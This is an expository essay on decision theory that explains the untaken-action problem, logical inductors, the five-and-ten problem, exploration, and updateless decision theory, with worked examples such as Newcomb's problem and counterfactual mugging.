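# Choosing policies from an earlier standpoint to avoid beliefs about untaken actions

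## Why beliefs about untaken actions can stay wrong

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose. Under its standard rule, the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. An action's conditional expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that the agent takes that action.

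The rule requires an action-conditional belief for every available action, meaning a belief about what will happen given that the agent takes that action. The agent takes only one action, so its experience tests only one of these beliefs. If it wrongly expects a good action to turn out badly, it avoids the action, sees nothing that contradicts the expectation, and avoids the action again next time. This is the untaken-action problem. People can often correct such mistakes by watching others, as when someone who distrusts the fish at a restaurant sees another diner enjoy it. An agent can't do this if its only evidence about an action is its own record of taking it.

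Some proposals try to avoid beliefs about untaken actions by having the agent choose a policy (a rule for which action to take after each possible observation or state of belief) from an earlier state of knowledge. One family uses a reasoner called a logical inductor and stops it early. Another uses infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which assign outcomes to every policy. Whether these proposals solve the problem or only move it elsewhere depends on exactly how beliefs about actions go wrong, and logical inductors give the clearest case.

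### A market in sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, and by the laws of probability a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. This matters for decisions because, when a program knows its own source code, what it will do is also a mathematical fact, about a computation it has not finished running.

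Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, handle this kind of uncertainty by treating probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$ the market posts a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and that price is the reasoner's probability for $\phi$ that day. A deductive process, like a slow theorem prover, keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. Traders bet against the prices. Each trader is a program that takes the day number and the price history as input and outputs buy and sell orders. It counts as efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

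A trader may hold shares in sentences that are still unsettled, so its net worth is calculated under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is propositionally consistent with what the deductive process has proved by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, are bounded below but not above. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any market that meets it.

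For instance, a market that left "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever would fail the criterion. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the theorem prover reached the sentence, the trader would make 50 cents on every purchase, forever and with no further risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process, though it is far too slow to run in practice. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, lists twelve properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues built the inductor to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow.

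One consequence of the criterion is provability induction. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of theorems, then the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ tends to 1, however long the proofs are. The criterion concerns only the long run, so a market can still meet it if all its prices are set to zero on day 23. But for an ordinary sentence such an error does not last, because some trader could profit endlessly from a price that stayed wrong. The system corrects prices only through the money lost on bad ones.

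An agent choosing between actions needs conditional prices, and the correction can fail for these. The price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is the ratio $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi\wedge\psi)/\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)$, where $\wedge$ means "and". To bet on this ratio, a trader can buy a conditional contract on $\phi$ given $\psi$ at price $p$ by buying one share of $\phi\wedge\psi$ and selling $p$ shares of $\psi$. If $p$ equals the current ratio, the package costs nothing up front. It gains $1-p$ if both sentences turn out true and loses $p$ if $\psi$ is true and $\phi$ false. If $\psi$ is false, every share in the package is worthless, so the bet is void and the trader neither gains nor loses.

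### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill, and it cares only about the money, so it should obviously take the \$10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, and it uses this choice to show how hard it is to write down a reasoner that reliably gets it right. If the agent is certain that it will take the \$5, the probability of taking the \$10 is zero, and the conditional probability of anything given that it takes the \$10 is $0/0$.

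One might hope that a little uncertainty removes the trouble. In a version due to Scott Garrabrant the division is always well defined and the agent still goes wrong. On day $n$ the agent $A_n$ consults a logical inductor and acts as follows:

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>\mathbb{E}_n(U_n\mid A_n=10)\\ 10 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the expected value computed from the day's prices, and the utility is $U_n=A_n/10$, so the \$5 is worth 0.5 and the \$10 is worth 1. This is the simplest form of logical-inductor decision theory, in which the agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility according to the market. For some logical inductors, the agent takes the \$5 forever, so we can't prove in general that it ends up taking the \$10, as we would like.

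The construction starts with one trader holding most of the money in the market. The usual method for building an inductor, which simulates traders with limited budgets, allows this. The rich trader uses its money to hold the market's conditional expected utility for the \$5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and for the \$10 near 0, which is far too low.

Some illustrative numbers show what this costs. Say that on a given day "the agent takes 10" trades at 2 cents, and "the agent takes 10 and gets utility 1" trades at 0.02 cents. The ratio is 0.01. If the market puts the remaining probability on a utility of zero, the \$10 has a conditional expected utility of 0.01 against 0.5 for the \$5. To hold the ratio there, the rich trader sells 1,000 conditional contracts: it sells 1,000 shares of the second sentence for 20 cents in total and buys 10 shares of the first for 20 cents. If the agent took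 the \$10, the trader would owe \$1,000 and collect \$10, a loss of \$990. But the agent compares 0.01 with 0.5 and takes the \$5. All the shares expire worthless, the trader has lost nothing, and the next day it does the same again. (This assumes that the deductive process settles what the agent did before the next round. If that takes longer, the trader can play the trick on days spaced further apart.)

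A trader that takes the other side and buys the 1,000 contracts at this absurd price still doesn't exploit the market, because exploitation requires the trader's possible worth to have a floor but no ceiling. While the day's choice is open, the trader's worth is \$990 higher under the assignment where the agent takes the \$10 and gets utility 1, \$10 lower where the agent takes the \$10 and gets nothing, and unchanged where the agent takes the \$5. By the next day only the last assignment remains, so the trader's gains never accumulate and its worth has a ceiling. Raising the stake day by day would lift the ceiling, but it would also lower the floor in proportion for as long as the deductive process has not excluded the assignment where the \$10 yields nothing.

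Provability induction does not help either. "If the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" is a theorem for every $n$, so its price has to approach 1. It is false only if the agent takes the \$10 and does not get utility 1. With the numbers above, that outcome has a price of 1.98 cents, so the theorem trades at just over 98 cents. As the price of "the agent takes 10" falls towards zero on later days, the price of the theorem rises towards a dollar while the conditional probability stays at 0.01. An "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so a market can price all such sentences correctly and still have the conditional probability wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditional prices behave well in another sense, because prices conditional on a fixed sentence $\psi$ form a logical inductor for the theory with $\psi$ added as an axiom. But when $\psi$ is refutable,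 the enlarged theory proves everything, so this result guarantees nothing about the conditional prices.

This toy case can be repaired by requiring the market to give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process has already proved, and to respect propositional logic every day. Once the prover has shown that taking the \$10 yields utility 1, the combination "takes 10 and does not get 1" has probability zero. The conditional probability of utility 1 given the \$10 is then 1 whenever the agent gives taking the \$10 any positive probability, and the agent takes it. The repair works because $U_n=A_n/10$ makes the consequence of each action a trivial theorem. But an agent would consult a logical inductor instead of just a theorem prover exactly when it lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to. It then has to generalise from earlier rounds, and it did not take the \$10 in any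 of them.

Another suggestion is to give some traders enough money to keep every action's probability above a minimum. This fails because the rich trader loses money when the agent takes the \$10, but loses nothing from the mere belief that the agent might take it.

A hostile trader with most of the money is a contrived worst case, and with a different distribution of starting wealth the same agent would take the \$10. But the logical induction criterion allows either distribution, so satisfying it does not guarantee that the agent chooses well. A similar failure occurs without a market. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "taking 5 yields $x$, and taking 10 yields $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 0.

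- Suppose $P$ is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.
- In that case the first half of $P$ is true, and so is the second, because "the agent takes 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
- So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent's formal system can itself carry out this reasoning.
- By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" can prove $P$.

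So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the \$5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not help, because the long search caused the error.

### Making the agent explore

If nothing tests the agent's belief about the \$10, the natural remedy is to make it take the \$10 now and then. Being unsure of its own action is not enough, as an example in Demski and Garrabrant shows. An agent almost always takes the left path and could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other things would go badly too. Its expectation about going right is well defined, but if it always goes left because of that expectation, it is reasoning badly.

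Exploration with probability $\varepsilon$, or epsilon-exploration, makes the agent sometimes take actions it would otherwise avoid. In the market version, the agent takes the \$5 if the price of "the agent takes 5" is below $\varepsilon$, takes the \$10 if the price of "the agent takes 10" is below $\varepsilon$, and otherwise compares expected utilities as before. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and suppose the agent has settled on the \$5. The price of "the agent takes 10" falls, and as soon as it drops below a cent, the agent takes the \$10 and anyone who bought at that price collects a dollar. The price can't stay well above a cent either, because the agent would then keep taking the \$5 and buyers would keep losing. The agent therefore ends up taking the \$10 about once in a hundred rounds, in a pattern that no efficient trader can predict well enough to profit from.

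Now the rich trader's contracts sometimes come due. It loses \$990 about once every hundred rounds, so a fortune of \$1 million lasts about 100,000 rounds. After that, the conditional price of the \$10 can reach its correct value, and the agent takes the \$10 in all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the rounds.

Proof-based agents have an analogous device, the chicken rule. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains an early statement of it. (In UDT, or updateless decision theory, an agent evaluates its choices by an earlier state of belief, without conditioning on what it has learned since. The oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever halts, and so whether a given statement has a proof.) The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action. A system that proves only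 truths therefore never proves that the agent will not take an action. Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes the rest of the procedure. For each action, the agent looks for a proof that taking it leads to some utility, then takes the action with the highest proven utility. The spurious proof above depended on the agent not taking the \$10. Under the chicken rule, a proof that the agent will not take the \$10 would make the agent take it, so the argument fails. Later formulations in provability logic work without the rule.

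An agent that explores by taking every available action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision will eventually take the terrible ones. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the chance that the agent never takes a given bad action in 10,000 decisions is below one in 10,000. Taking that action may be tolerable if it loses \$5, but not if it cannot be undone. Lowering $\varepsilon$ delays the bad action but slows learning by the same factor.

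The other, more fundamental objection is that the agent uses evidence from actions triggered by the exploration clause to judge actions it would take because they looked best. The agent learns from exploration only if it cannot tell beforehand that it is about to explore. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it could treat exploration as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary choice. But this unpredictability also means that nobody of equal ability can foresee an explored action, whereas others can often foresee a settled habit.

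In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a superb judge of character or can simply read the agent's source code. A one-off theft caused by the exploration clause may well benefit the agent, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it and may regard it as a meaningless anomaly. But the agent would not get the job if it were disposed to steal, so an agent that learns about theft from its explored thefts draws the wrong conclusion about whether stealing benefits it. The chicken rule is odd in a related way, because in some of the mathematical models on which the agent's reasoning relies, the agent takes the untaken action only because the chicken clause fired.

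### A predictor no stronger than the agent

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, is the standard example of a world that responds to predictions. An agent may take either both of two boxes or only the second. The first box holds \$1,000. The second holds \$1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the boxes contain, taking both yields \$1,000 more than taking only the second, yet agents who take only the second tend to get \$1,000,000, while those who take both tend to get \$1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives a program in which the universe fills the boxes by running the agent's own code, so the prediction is always correct.

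Garrabrant's variant for the exploring agent uses a much weaker predictor, namely the agent's own market. The bills are as before, but the agent also receives up to \$100 in proportion to the probability that the market gave to its taking the \$5:

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\cdot\mathbb{P}_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

Dividing by 1,000 only keeps the utility between 0 and 1. In dollars, with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the payoffs for an agent with either settled habit are these:

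| What the market expects | Agent takes the \$5 | Agent takes the \$10 |
|---|---|---|
| The \$5, with probability 99% | \$104 | \$109 |
| The \$10, with probability 99% | \$6 | \$11 |

Suppose the agent starts with a habit of taking the \$5. It receives \$104 a round, and \$109 on the rare rounds when it explores by taking the \$10. The market's prediction is the same on those rounds because it doesn't reflect that the agent is about to explore. The agent concludes, correctly given its evidence, that the \$10 pays \$5 more, and it switches. The market's prediction then shifts to the \$10, and the bonus disappears. When the agent now explores by taking the \$5, it gets \$6 instead of \$11, which confirms the new habit. The agent settles at \$11 a round, although a steady habit of taking the \$5 would have brought it \$104.

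No belief here goes untested, which makes this a different failure from the rich trader's. The agent has plenty of data on both actions. But the data concern what happens when it deviates from a habit by surprise, and what the agent needs to know is what a different habit would bring. A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would close the gap, because exploring into the \$5 would then pay \$105 and exploring into the \$10 would pay \$10. One could also try to explore over whole policies, so that the prediction has something to respond to. (Garrabrant paired the untaken-action problem with a second obstacle, the lack of any way for a logical inductor to act on its earlier beliefs as an updateless agent would.)

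The same thing happens between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. The agent's random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions, so they give the agent a better result than cooperating, and it learns to defect. The opponent learns to predict this and defects too.

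Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the value of each action from the rewards they receive. In Newcomb-like settings, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. "Always take the \$5" is not ratifiable in the game above, because when the agent follows it, the market predicts the \$5, and the best action given that prediction is to take the \$10.

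Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, keep the focus on actions but drop conditional expectations altogether. They agree with Garrabrant that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor fails. They grant that randomising over actions can repair it, but do not think a theory of rationality should require this. Their agents consider hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if the agent also keeps testing it, by doing what it recommends, and the total shortfall between promised and received rewards keeps growing. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed, on average, the rewards it receives.

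In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the \$10 and get utility 1" is correct every time the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and in the long run it takes the \$10. Oesterheld and colleagues build such agents by running an auction in which the highest bid decides the action. Unlike in the inductor's market, a rich pessimistic trader can't hold down the price in this auction, because a low bid loses to any higher one.

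These agents also learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This follows from a theorem that covers any option that pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent chooses it, as the single box does when the predictor is accurate. When the market is the predictor, taking the \$5 guarantees only \$5, so the theorem guarantees no more than that. Exploration also remains dangerous, because the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts a high reward from a disastrous action just as it tests any other.

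## What changes when the choice is between policies

With auctions and random exploration, the agent still chooses one action at a time. In updateless proposals, it chooses a whole policy $\pi$, which assigns an action $\pi(o)$ to each observation $o$. To compare policies, the agent needs beliefs that have not been updated on any of those observations. This earlier standpoint is usually its prior, the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

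Write $A$ for the agent's action, $\Pi$ for its policy and $\mathbb{E}$ for the expected value under the prior. The two rules are then:

$$\text{Action rule: after observing } o, \text{ take the } a \text{ that maximises } \mathbb{E}(U\mid o,\,A=a).$$

$$\text{Policy rule: find the } \pi \text{ that maximises } \mathbb{E}(U\mid \Pi=\pi), \text{ then take } \pi(o).$$

Under the policy rule, the agent uses the observation only to find the right row of a table it has already chosen. For most everyday problems this makes no difference, as Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* notes. To see why, split a policy's value by observation:

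$$\mathbb{E}(U\mid \Pi=\pi)=\sum_o P(o\mid \Pi=\pi)\;\mathbb{E}(U\mid o,\,\Pi=\pi).$$

If what the agent will observe does not depend on its policy, and what follows each observation depends only on the action the agent takes there, then each term involves one row of the table. The agent can therefore maximise the terms separately, and the best policy consists of the best action given each observation. The rules can select different actions in a policy-dependent environment, where what happens depends on the agent's policy and not only on the actions it takes. A predictor creates such an environment if it responds to what the agent would have done after some other observation.

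*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that policy selection can only help, because one available policy is to do whatever the action rule recommends after each observation. This is right if the agent evaluates the policies correctly, but an agent with a badly wrong prior may choose a worse policy than that one.

### A coin toss judged before and after

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of the difference. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

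| Policy | If tails | If heads | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −\$100 | \$10,000 | \$4,950 | −\$100 |
| Refuse | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 | \$0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying after tails has an expected value of $0.5\times(-100)+0.5\times 10{,}000=4{,}950$ dollars. After tails, paying only loses the agent \$100. An agent that follows the action rule therefore refuses, while one that follows the policy rule pays, because the payoff after heads depends on the policy's row for tails. If the agent had known about the deal in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit \$1,000 if it refused. Nesov's agent has no chance to sign one, but it still pays if it follows the policy rule.

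Whether paying is rational remains in dispute. The agent knows that the coin landed tails and that it can't get the \$10,000, but people who would pay do better on average than people who would not. For the untaken-action problem, the important question is how the agent could know that paying is worth \$4,950. It has to believe something about how Omega behaves after heads, which an agent that sees tails never observes. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest.

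A reader of Nesov's post showed how much this matters by inventing an opposite predictor, which gives \$10,000 to agents that would refuse Omega and nothing to the rest. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability $p$ to meeting the opposite predictor and $1-p$ to meeting Omega. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and one of refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so the agent should pay only if $p$ is below about 0.33. An agent that strictly follows the policy rule keeps using this $p$ even after Omega has asked for the money, so it does not use the meeting to correct a mistaken $p$.

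An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because a policy may list different actions for different evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where the agent is asked for \$10 if the coin lands one way and can receive \$100 if it lands the other. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay when the chance of being on the losing side is below 10/11. If Omega instead pays out according to how likely the agent is to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to pay regardless of what the tosses show. So the agent should use its evidence to the extent that the predictor's reasoning takes that evidence into account. But the agent's prior must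 already include knowledge of what kind of predictor it faces.

### Versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. In the version now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses an action for one observation at a time. After observing $o$, it takes the action $a$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}(U\mid \Pi(o)=a)$. It calculates this expectation from its prior, but treats its actions after other observations as uncertain facts.

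This can make the agent fail to coordinate with itself, as an example from Demski and colleagues shows. An agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and have it choose again. It gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that it presses red in the other round, whatever it does in this one. Red is then worth \$4.50 and green \$1, so it presses red, and the same reasoning makes it press red in the other round. Each choice is the best reply to the other, but the agent gets \$5 instead of the \$10 it could have had.

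UDT 1.1 is the policy rule stated above. The agent compares all four tables, worth \$10, \$5, \$0 and \$0, and presses green twice. UDT 2 represents policies as programs and lets the agent decide how long to think before it settles on one. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai presents it as an attempt to fix some problems in UDT 1.1 but admits to not being very happy with it. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* uses "policy selection" for a similar approach in which the agent has a small, fixed amount of time to choose its policy and thinks further afterwards.

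### A belief about a policy is still a conditional belief

Choosing from the prior and choosing a whole policy are separate changes, and an agent can make one without the other. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that acts repeatedly in a world with a hidden state, which may influence both what the agent observes and what it does. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a_t$ the next action, $e_t$ the observation that follows, and $m$ the last step of the agent's life. The agent can predict $e_t$ in two ways:

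$$\mu(e_t\mid h,\,a_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu(e_t\mid h,\,a_t,\,\pi_{t+1:m}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the world. The left-hand expression uses only the next action as evidence, while the right-hand one also uses what the agent would do later in every situation that might arise.

An agent that conditions on its whole policy can act differently from one that conditions only on its next action. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and later it may meet a kitten. Both kinds of agent would decline to pet the kitten, because petting is evidence of infection. The agent that conditions on its whole policy infers from the start that it is probably healthy, because its policy is not to pet kittens, so it skips the doctor. The agent that conditions only on its next action doesn't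 draw this conclusion unless it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

Both agents update on the history, so neither is updateless. Both would refuse to pay Omega after the coin lands tails. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look into the opaque box first, both avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents. An agent that chose "take one box whatever I see" from its prior would have no reason to avoid looking.

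| Rule | Beliefs the agent uses | What it supposes about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | Prior and everything observed | Its next action |
| Policy-evidential | Prior and everything observed | Its next action and all later ones |
| UDT 1.0 | Prior only | Its action after one observation |
| UDT 1.1 | Prior only | Its whole policy |

In every row of the table, an option's value is an expectation given a supposition about the agent's own behaviour. That supposition is false for all but one of the options. The suppositions and background beliefs differ from row to row, but the agent always needs to know what would happen if it did something it will not do.

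The zero-probability problem also arises for policies. The policy-evidential agent conditions on the set of all histories that fit the policy, so that set must have positive probability. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action a positive probability, and they limit the agent to a finite lifetime, because an infinitely long policy typically has probability zero. Even a finite policy can be very improbable. If the model gives each of ten successive actions a probability of 1%, independently, the whole sequence has probability $10^{-20}$, and the agent's estimate of what the policy brings depends on that tiny part of its model. Everitt and colleagues can ignore this problem because they assume an accurate model and study only mistakes in planning. Soares and Fallenstein, however, warn that if an updateless agent evaluates policies by conditioning on the fact that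 its algorithm outputs $\pi$, the zero-probability problem could return for every $\pi$ that the algorithm does not output.

It can also be unclear what "given this policy" means, even for an ordinary prior. *The Happy Dance Problem* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which Omega fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the prior gives the large box a 50% chance of being full. One way to represent a policy is to set the probability of taking one box, given that the box is full, to 1 or 0 and leave the rest of the prior alone. But then the box is full half the time under either policy, and taking both boxes looks \$1,000 better whenever it is full. This calculation leaves out the link between the agent's policy and Omega's prediction. Adding the policy to the prior as a separate variable, with a stated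 relationship to everything else, fixes this, but someone has to supply that relationship, which is the information the agent was missing.

### Many more options and one choice

With 2 actions and 10 possible observations, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ policies, and the agent carries out one of them. If observations arrive in sequence, the number grows far faster, because a policy must specify an action for every possible history. *UDT1.01*, the first post in a series on finding a workable form of UDT, estimates about $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{O}|^n}$ policies for $n$ steps, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. Two actions, two observations and ten steps give more than $10^{300}$ policies.

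The number of policies is not in itself the problem. In an ordinary environment with 10 observations and 2 actions, the agent needs only 20 action-conditional beliefs to work out the value of all 1,024 policies. It could test all 20 by following one policy until every observation had come up, then doing the same with the policy that takes the other action each time.

This shortcut can fail in a policy-dependent environment, because what happens after one observation may depend on the other nine rows. *UDT1.01* describes the extreme case, an environment that rewards exactly one policy and punishes all others. An agent whose policy fails there learns that this policy was wrong but learns nothing about the remaining 1,023. Updateless choice is meant for environments that contain predictors, so the policy rule differs from the action rule in exactly the cases where evidence about one policy may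 be least informative about the others.

### The relocation argument

One can now state the objection that policies merely move the untaken-action problem elsewhere:

1. An agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility needs a value for every option.
2. When the agent selects a policy, its options are policies.
3. Only two things correct a mistaken value: trying the option, or proving what it leads to.
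4. The agent never tries most policies, and it cannot prove what most of them lead to.

Therefore, nothing corrects most of the values the agent assigns to policies. Choosing between policies replaces the unsupported beliefs about untaken actions with a larger number of unsupported beliefs about unchosen policies.

*UDT1.01* makes a similar argument from learning theory. UDT 1.1 needs an enormous amount of data about how the environment responds to each policy, and instead of learning it, the agent finds it "stuck in the problem description at the very start, with no explanation". Counterfactual mugging is an example, since the \$4,950 follows directly from Nesov's stipulations.

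The third premise is the easiest to attack. Evidence about one option often bears on another, as the 20 beliefs behind the 1,024 policies show, so an agent need not try a policy to learn about it. But the agent must then assume something about how outcomes under one policy relate to outcomes under another, and its experience may not test that assumption. Proof is also a weaker corrective than the premise suggests, because spurious proofs exist for policies as well as actions. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a program always outputs "Low", so one can prove in arithmetic that outputting "Medium" would lead to the best possible outcome. An evaluator that relies on such proofs may therefore recommend "Medium".

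The first premise is also open to challenge, since the auction agents of Oesterheld and colleagues don't form a conditional expectation for every option. But they can avoid this only by testing hypotheses, which amounts to trying the options.

Choosing between policies can still help despite this argument. An agent with an accurate prior gains \$4,950 from Omega that it would otherwise forgo, and it presses green twice. The objection concerns where an accurate prior would come from. For any particular proposal, we can ask where the values of unchosen policies come from and what would correct them if they were wrong.

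### Three ways to resist it

Demski and colleagues point out that before an agent has worked out which policy it will choose, the sentence "my policy is $\pi$" is neither a contradiction nor a tautology for the agent, so the agent can condition on that sentence without dividing by zero. The agent uses these early beliefs to value the policies it does not choose. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this idea to a logical inductor, with the state of the market as the observation. It also lets the agent be updateless about facts it has computed, as in the version of the mugging from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that replaces the coin with a computed bit.

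Ignorance guarantees that the conditional beliefs exist, but not that they are good. The cosmic-ray agent in the previous section also had a well-defined expectation about going right. Once an agent has chosen its policy, what it learns later can change the choice only in ways the policy already allows. It could choose a policy of thinking longer before deciding, but only if its early beliefs let it recognise that this was wise.

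An agent's hypotheses can include what would happen under each policy. In *UDT1.01*, an environment is a function that takes a policy and a history and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent feeds each policy into this function, so it never conditions on its own choice and can evaluate any policy, however improbable. Infra-Bayesian belief functions also give every policy an outcome. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

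Here the values come from the hypotheses, and experience can correct them only by refuting a hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction about the policy the agent actually follows. Suppose that on one hypothesis Omega is honest, and on another Omega collects after tails but never pays after heads. Paying is worth \$4,950 on the first and −\$50 on the second. An agent that always refuses will see requests for money after tails and nothing after heads on both hypotheses, so it could play forever without learning which is true. How much it can learn depends on which hypotheses it considers. *UDT1.01* argues that the class of all policy-dependent environments is far too rich for any agent to do well in all of them, and that progress requires restricting the class.

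If the situation recurs, the agent can try many policies, following each for a while and comparing the results. This answers both questions, since the values come from experience and further experience corrects them. Each trial must be long enough for the predictor to respond to the new policy instead of the old one, and for chance to average out. An agent that tries paying Omega for five rounds has about a 3% chance of seeing five tails and losing \$500 on a policy that is worth \$4,950 a round. In the environment that rewards one policy out of 1,024, an agent that tries them in random order needs about 512 such trials on average. Some situations allow no trials. Nesov specifies that the agent will never meet Omega again, so an agent that pays after tails loses its \$100 and never observes what Omega would have done after heads.

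## Selecting a policy with a logical inductor stopped early

Nesov's Omega tosses a physical coin, and an agent with a prior can judge its policies by the beliefs it held before the toss. A computer program may face the same deal over something it calculates, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. To be updateless about the digit, the program would have to judge its policies by what it believed before the calculation. If it reasons with a logical inductor, it isn't obvious what those beliefs are.

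### A bit the agent has already computed

The exploring agent that ended up with \$11 a round instead of \$104 went wrong because its predictor could not foresee its explorations. In the second half of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant removes this weakness and gets a different failure. The predictor is now a separate and far more powerful logical inductor, $\mathbb{Q}_n$. Its one disadvantage concerns a random bit $b_n$, which the agent knows when it acts and the predictor learns only much later. Until then the predictor treats 0 and 1 as equally likely, but it is always right about what the agent would do if someone fed it either value. The utility is

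$$U_n=\frac{A_n+b_n\cdot 100\cdot\mathbb{Q}_n(A_n=5\mid b_n=0)}{1000}.$$

The agent keeps the bill it takes. When the bit is 1, it also gets up to \$100, depending on how likely the predictor thinks it is to take the \$5 when the bit is 0. If the predictor is certain of the agent's policy, the payoffs in dollars are these:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the \$10 | \$10 | \$10 | \$10 |
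| Always take the \$5 | \$5 | \$105 | \$55 |
| Take the \$5 on 0 and the \$10 on 1 | \$5 | \$110 | \$57.50 |
| Take the \$10 on 0 and the \$5 on 1 | \$10 | \$5 | \$7.50 |

An agent that acts on its latest prices almost always takes the \$10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which its current action doesn't affect. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus to earn. So the agent averages about \$10, although a policy worth \$57.50 was available.

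Garrabrant grants that the set-up looks contrived but thinks the pattern is common. People who have no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even if others think less of them for it, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with this structure. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's payoff makes honesty his best strategy. If Alice shows her low cards, she loses nothing on them, but Bob will infer that a hidden card is high and she will lose \$1 on it, for an average loss of 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

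The failure also makes the agent unstable. Before it learns the bit, it can foresee that it will take the \$10 either way, and it would rather commit to taking the \$5 if the bit is 0. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes the same point about an AI that must write a successor to face Omega, where the coin is a digit of π. The AI cannot calculate the digit, but the successor can. The AI decides only whether the successor pays, so its decision amounts to a bet that wins \$10,000 if the digit is odd and loses \$100 if it is even. An AI that accepts bets on unknown digits at even odds should take this one, which has an expected value of \$4,950. If the digit is even, the successor it built will then hand over \$100, although that fact is as plain to the successor as 2+2=4.

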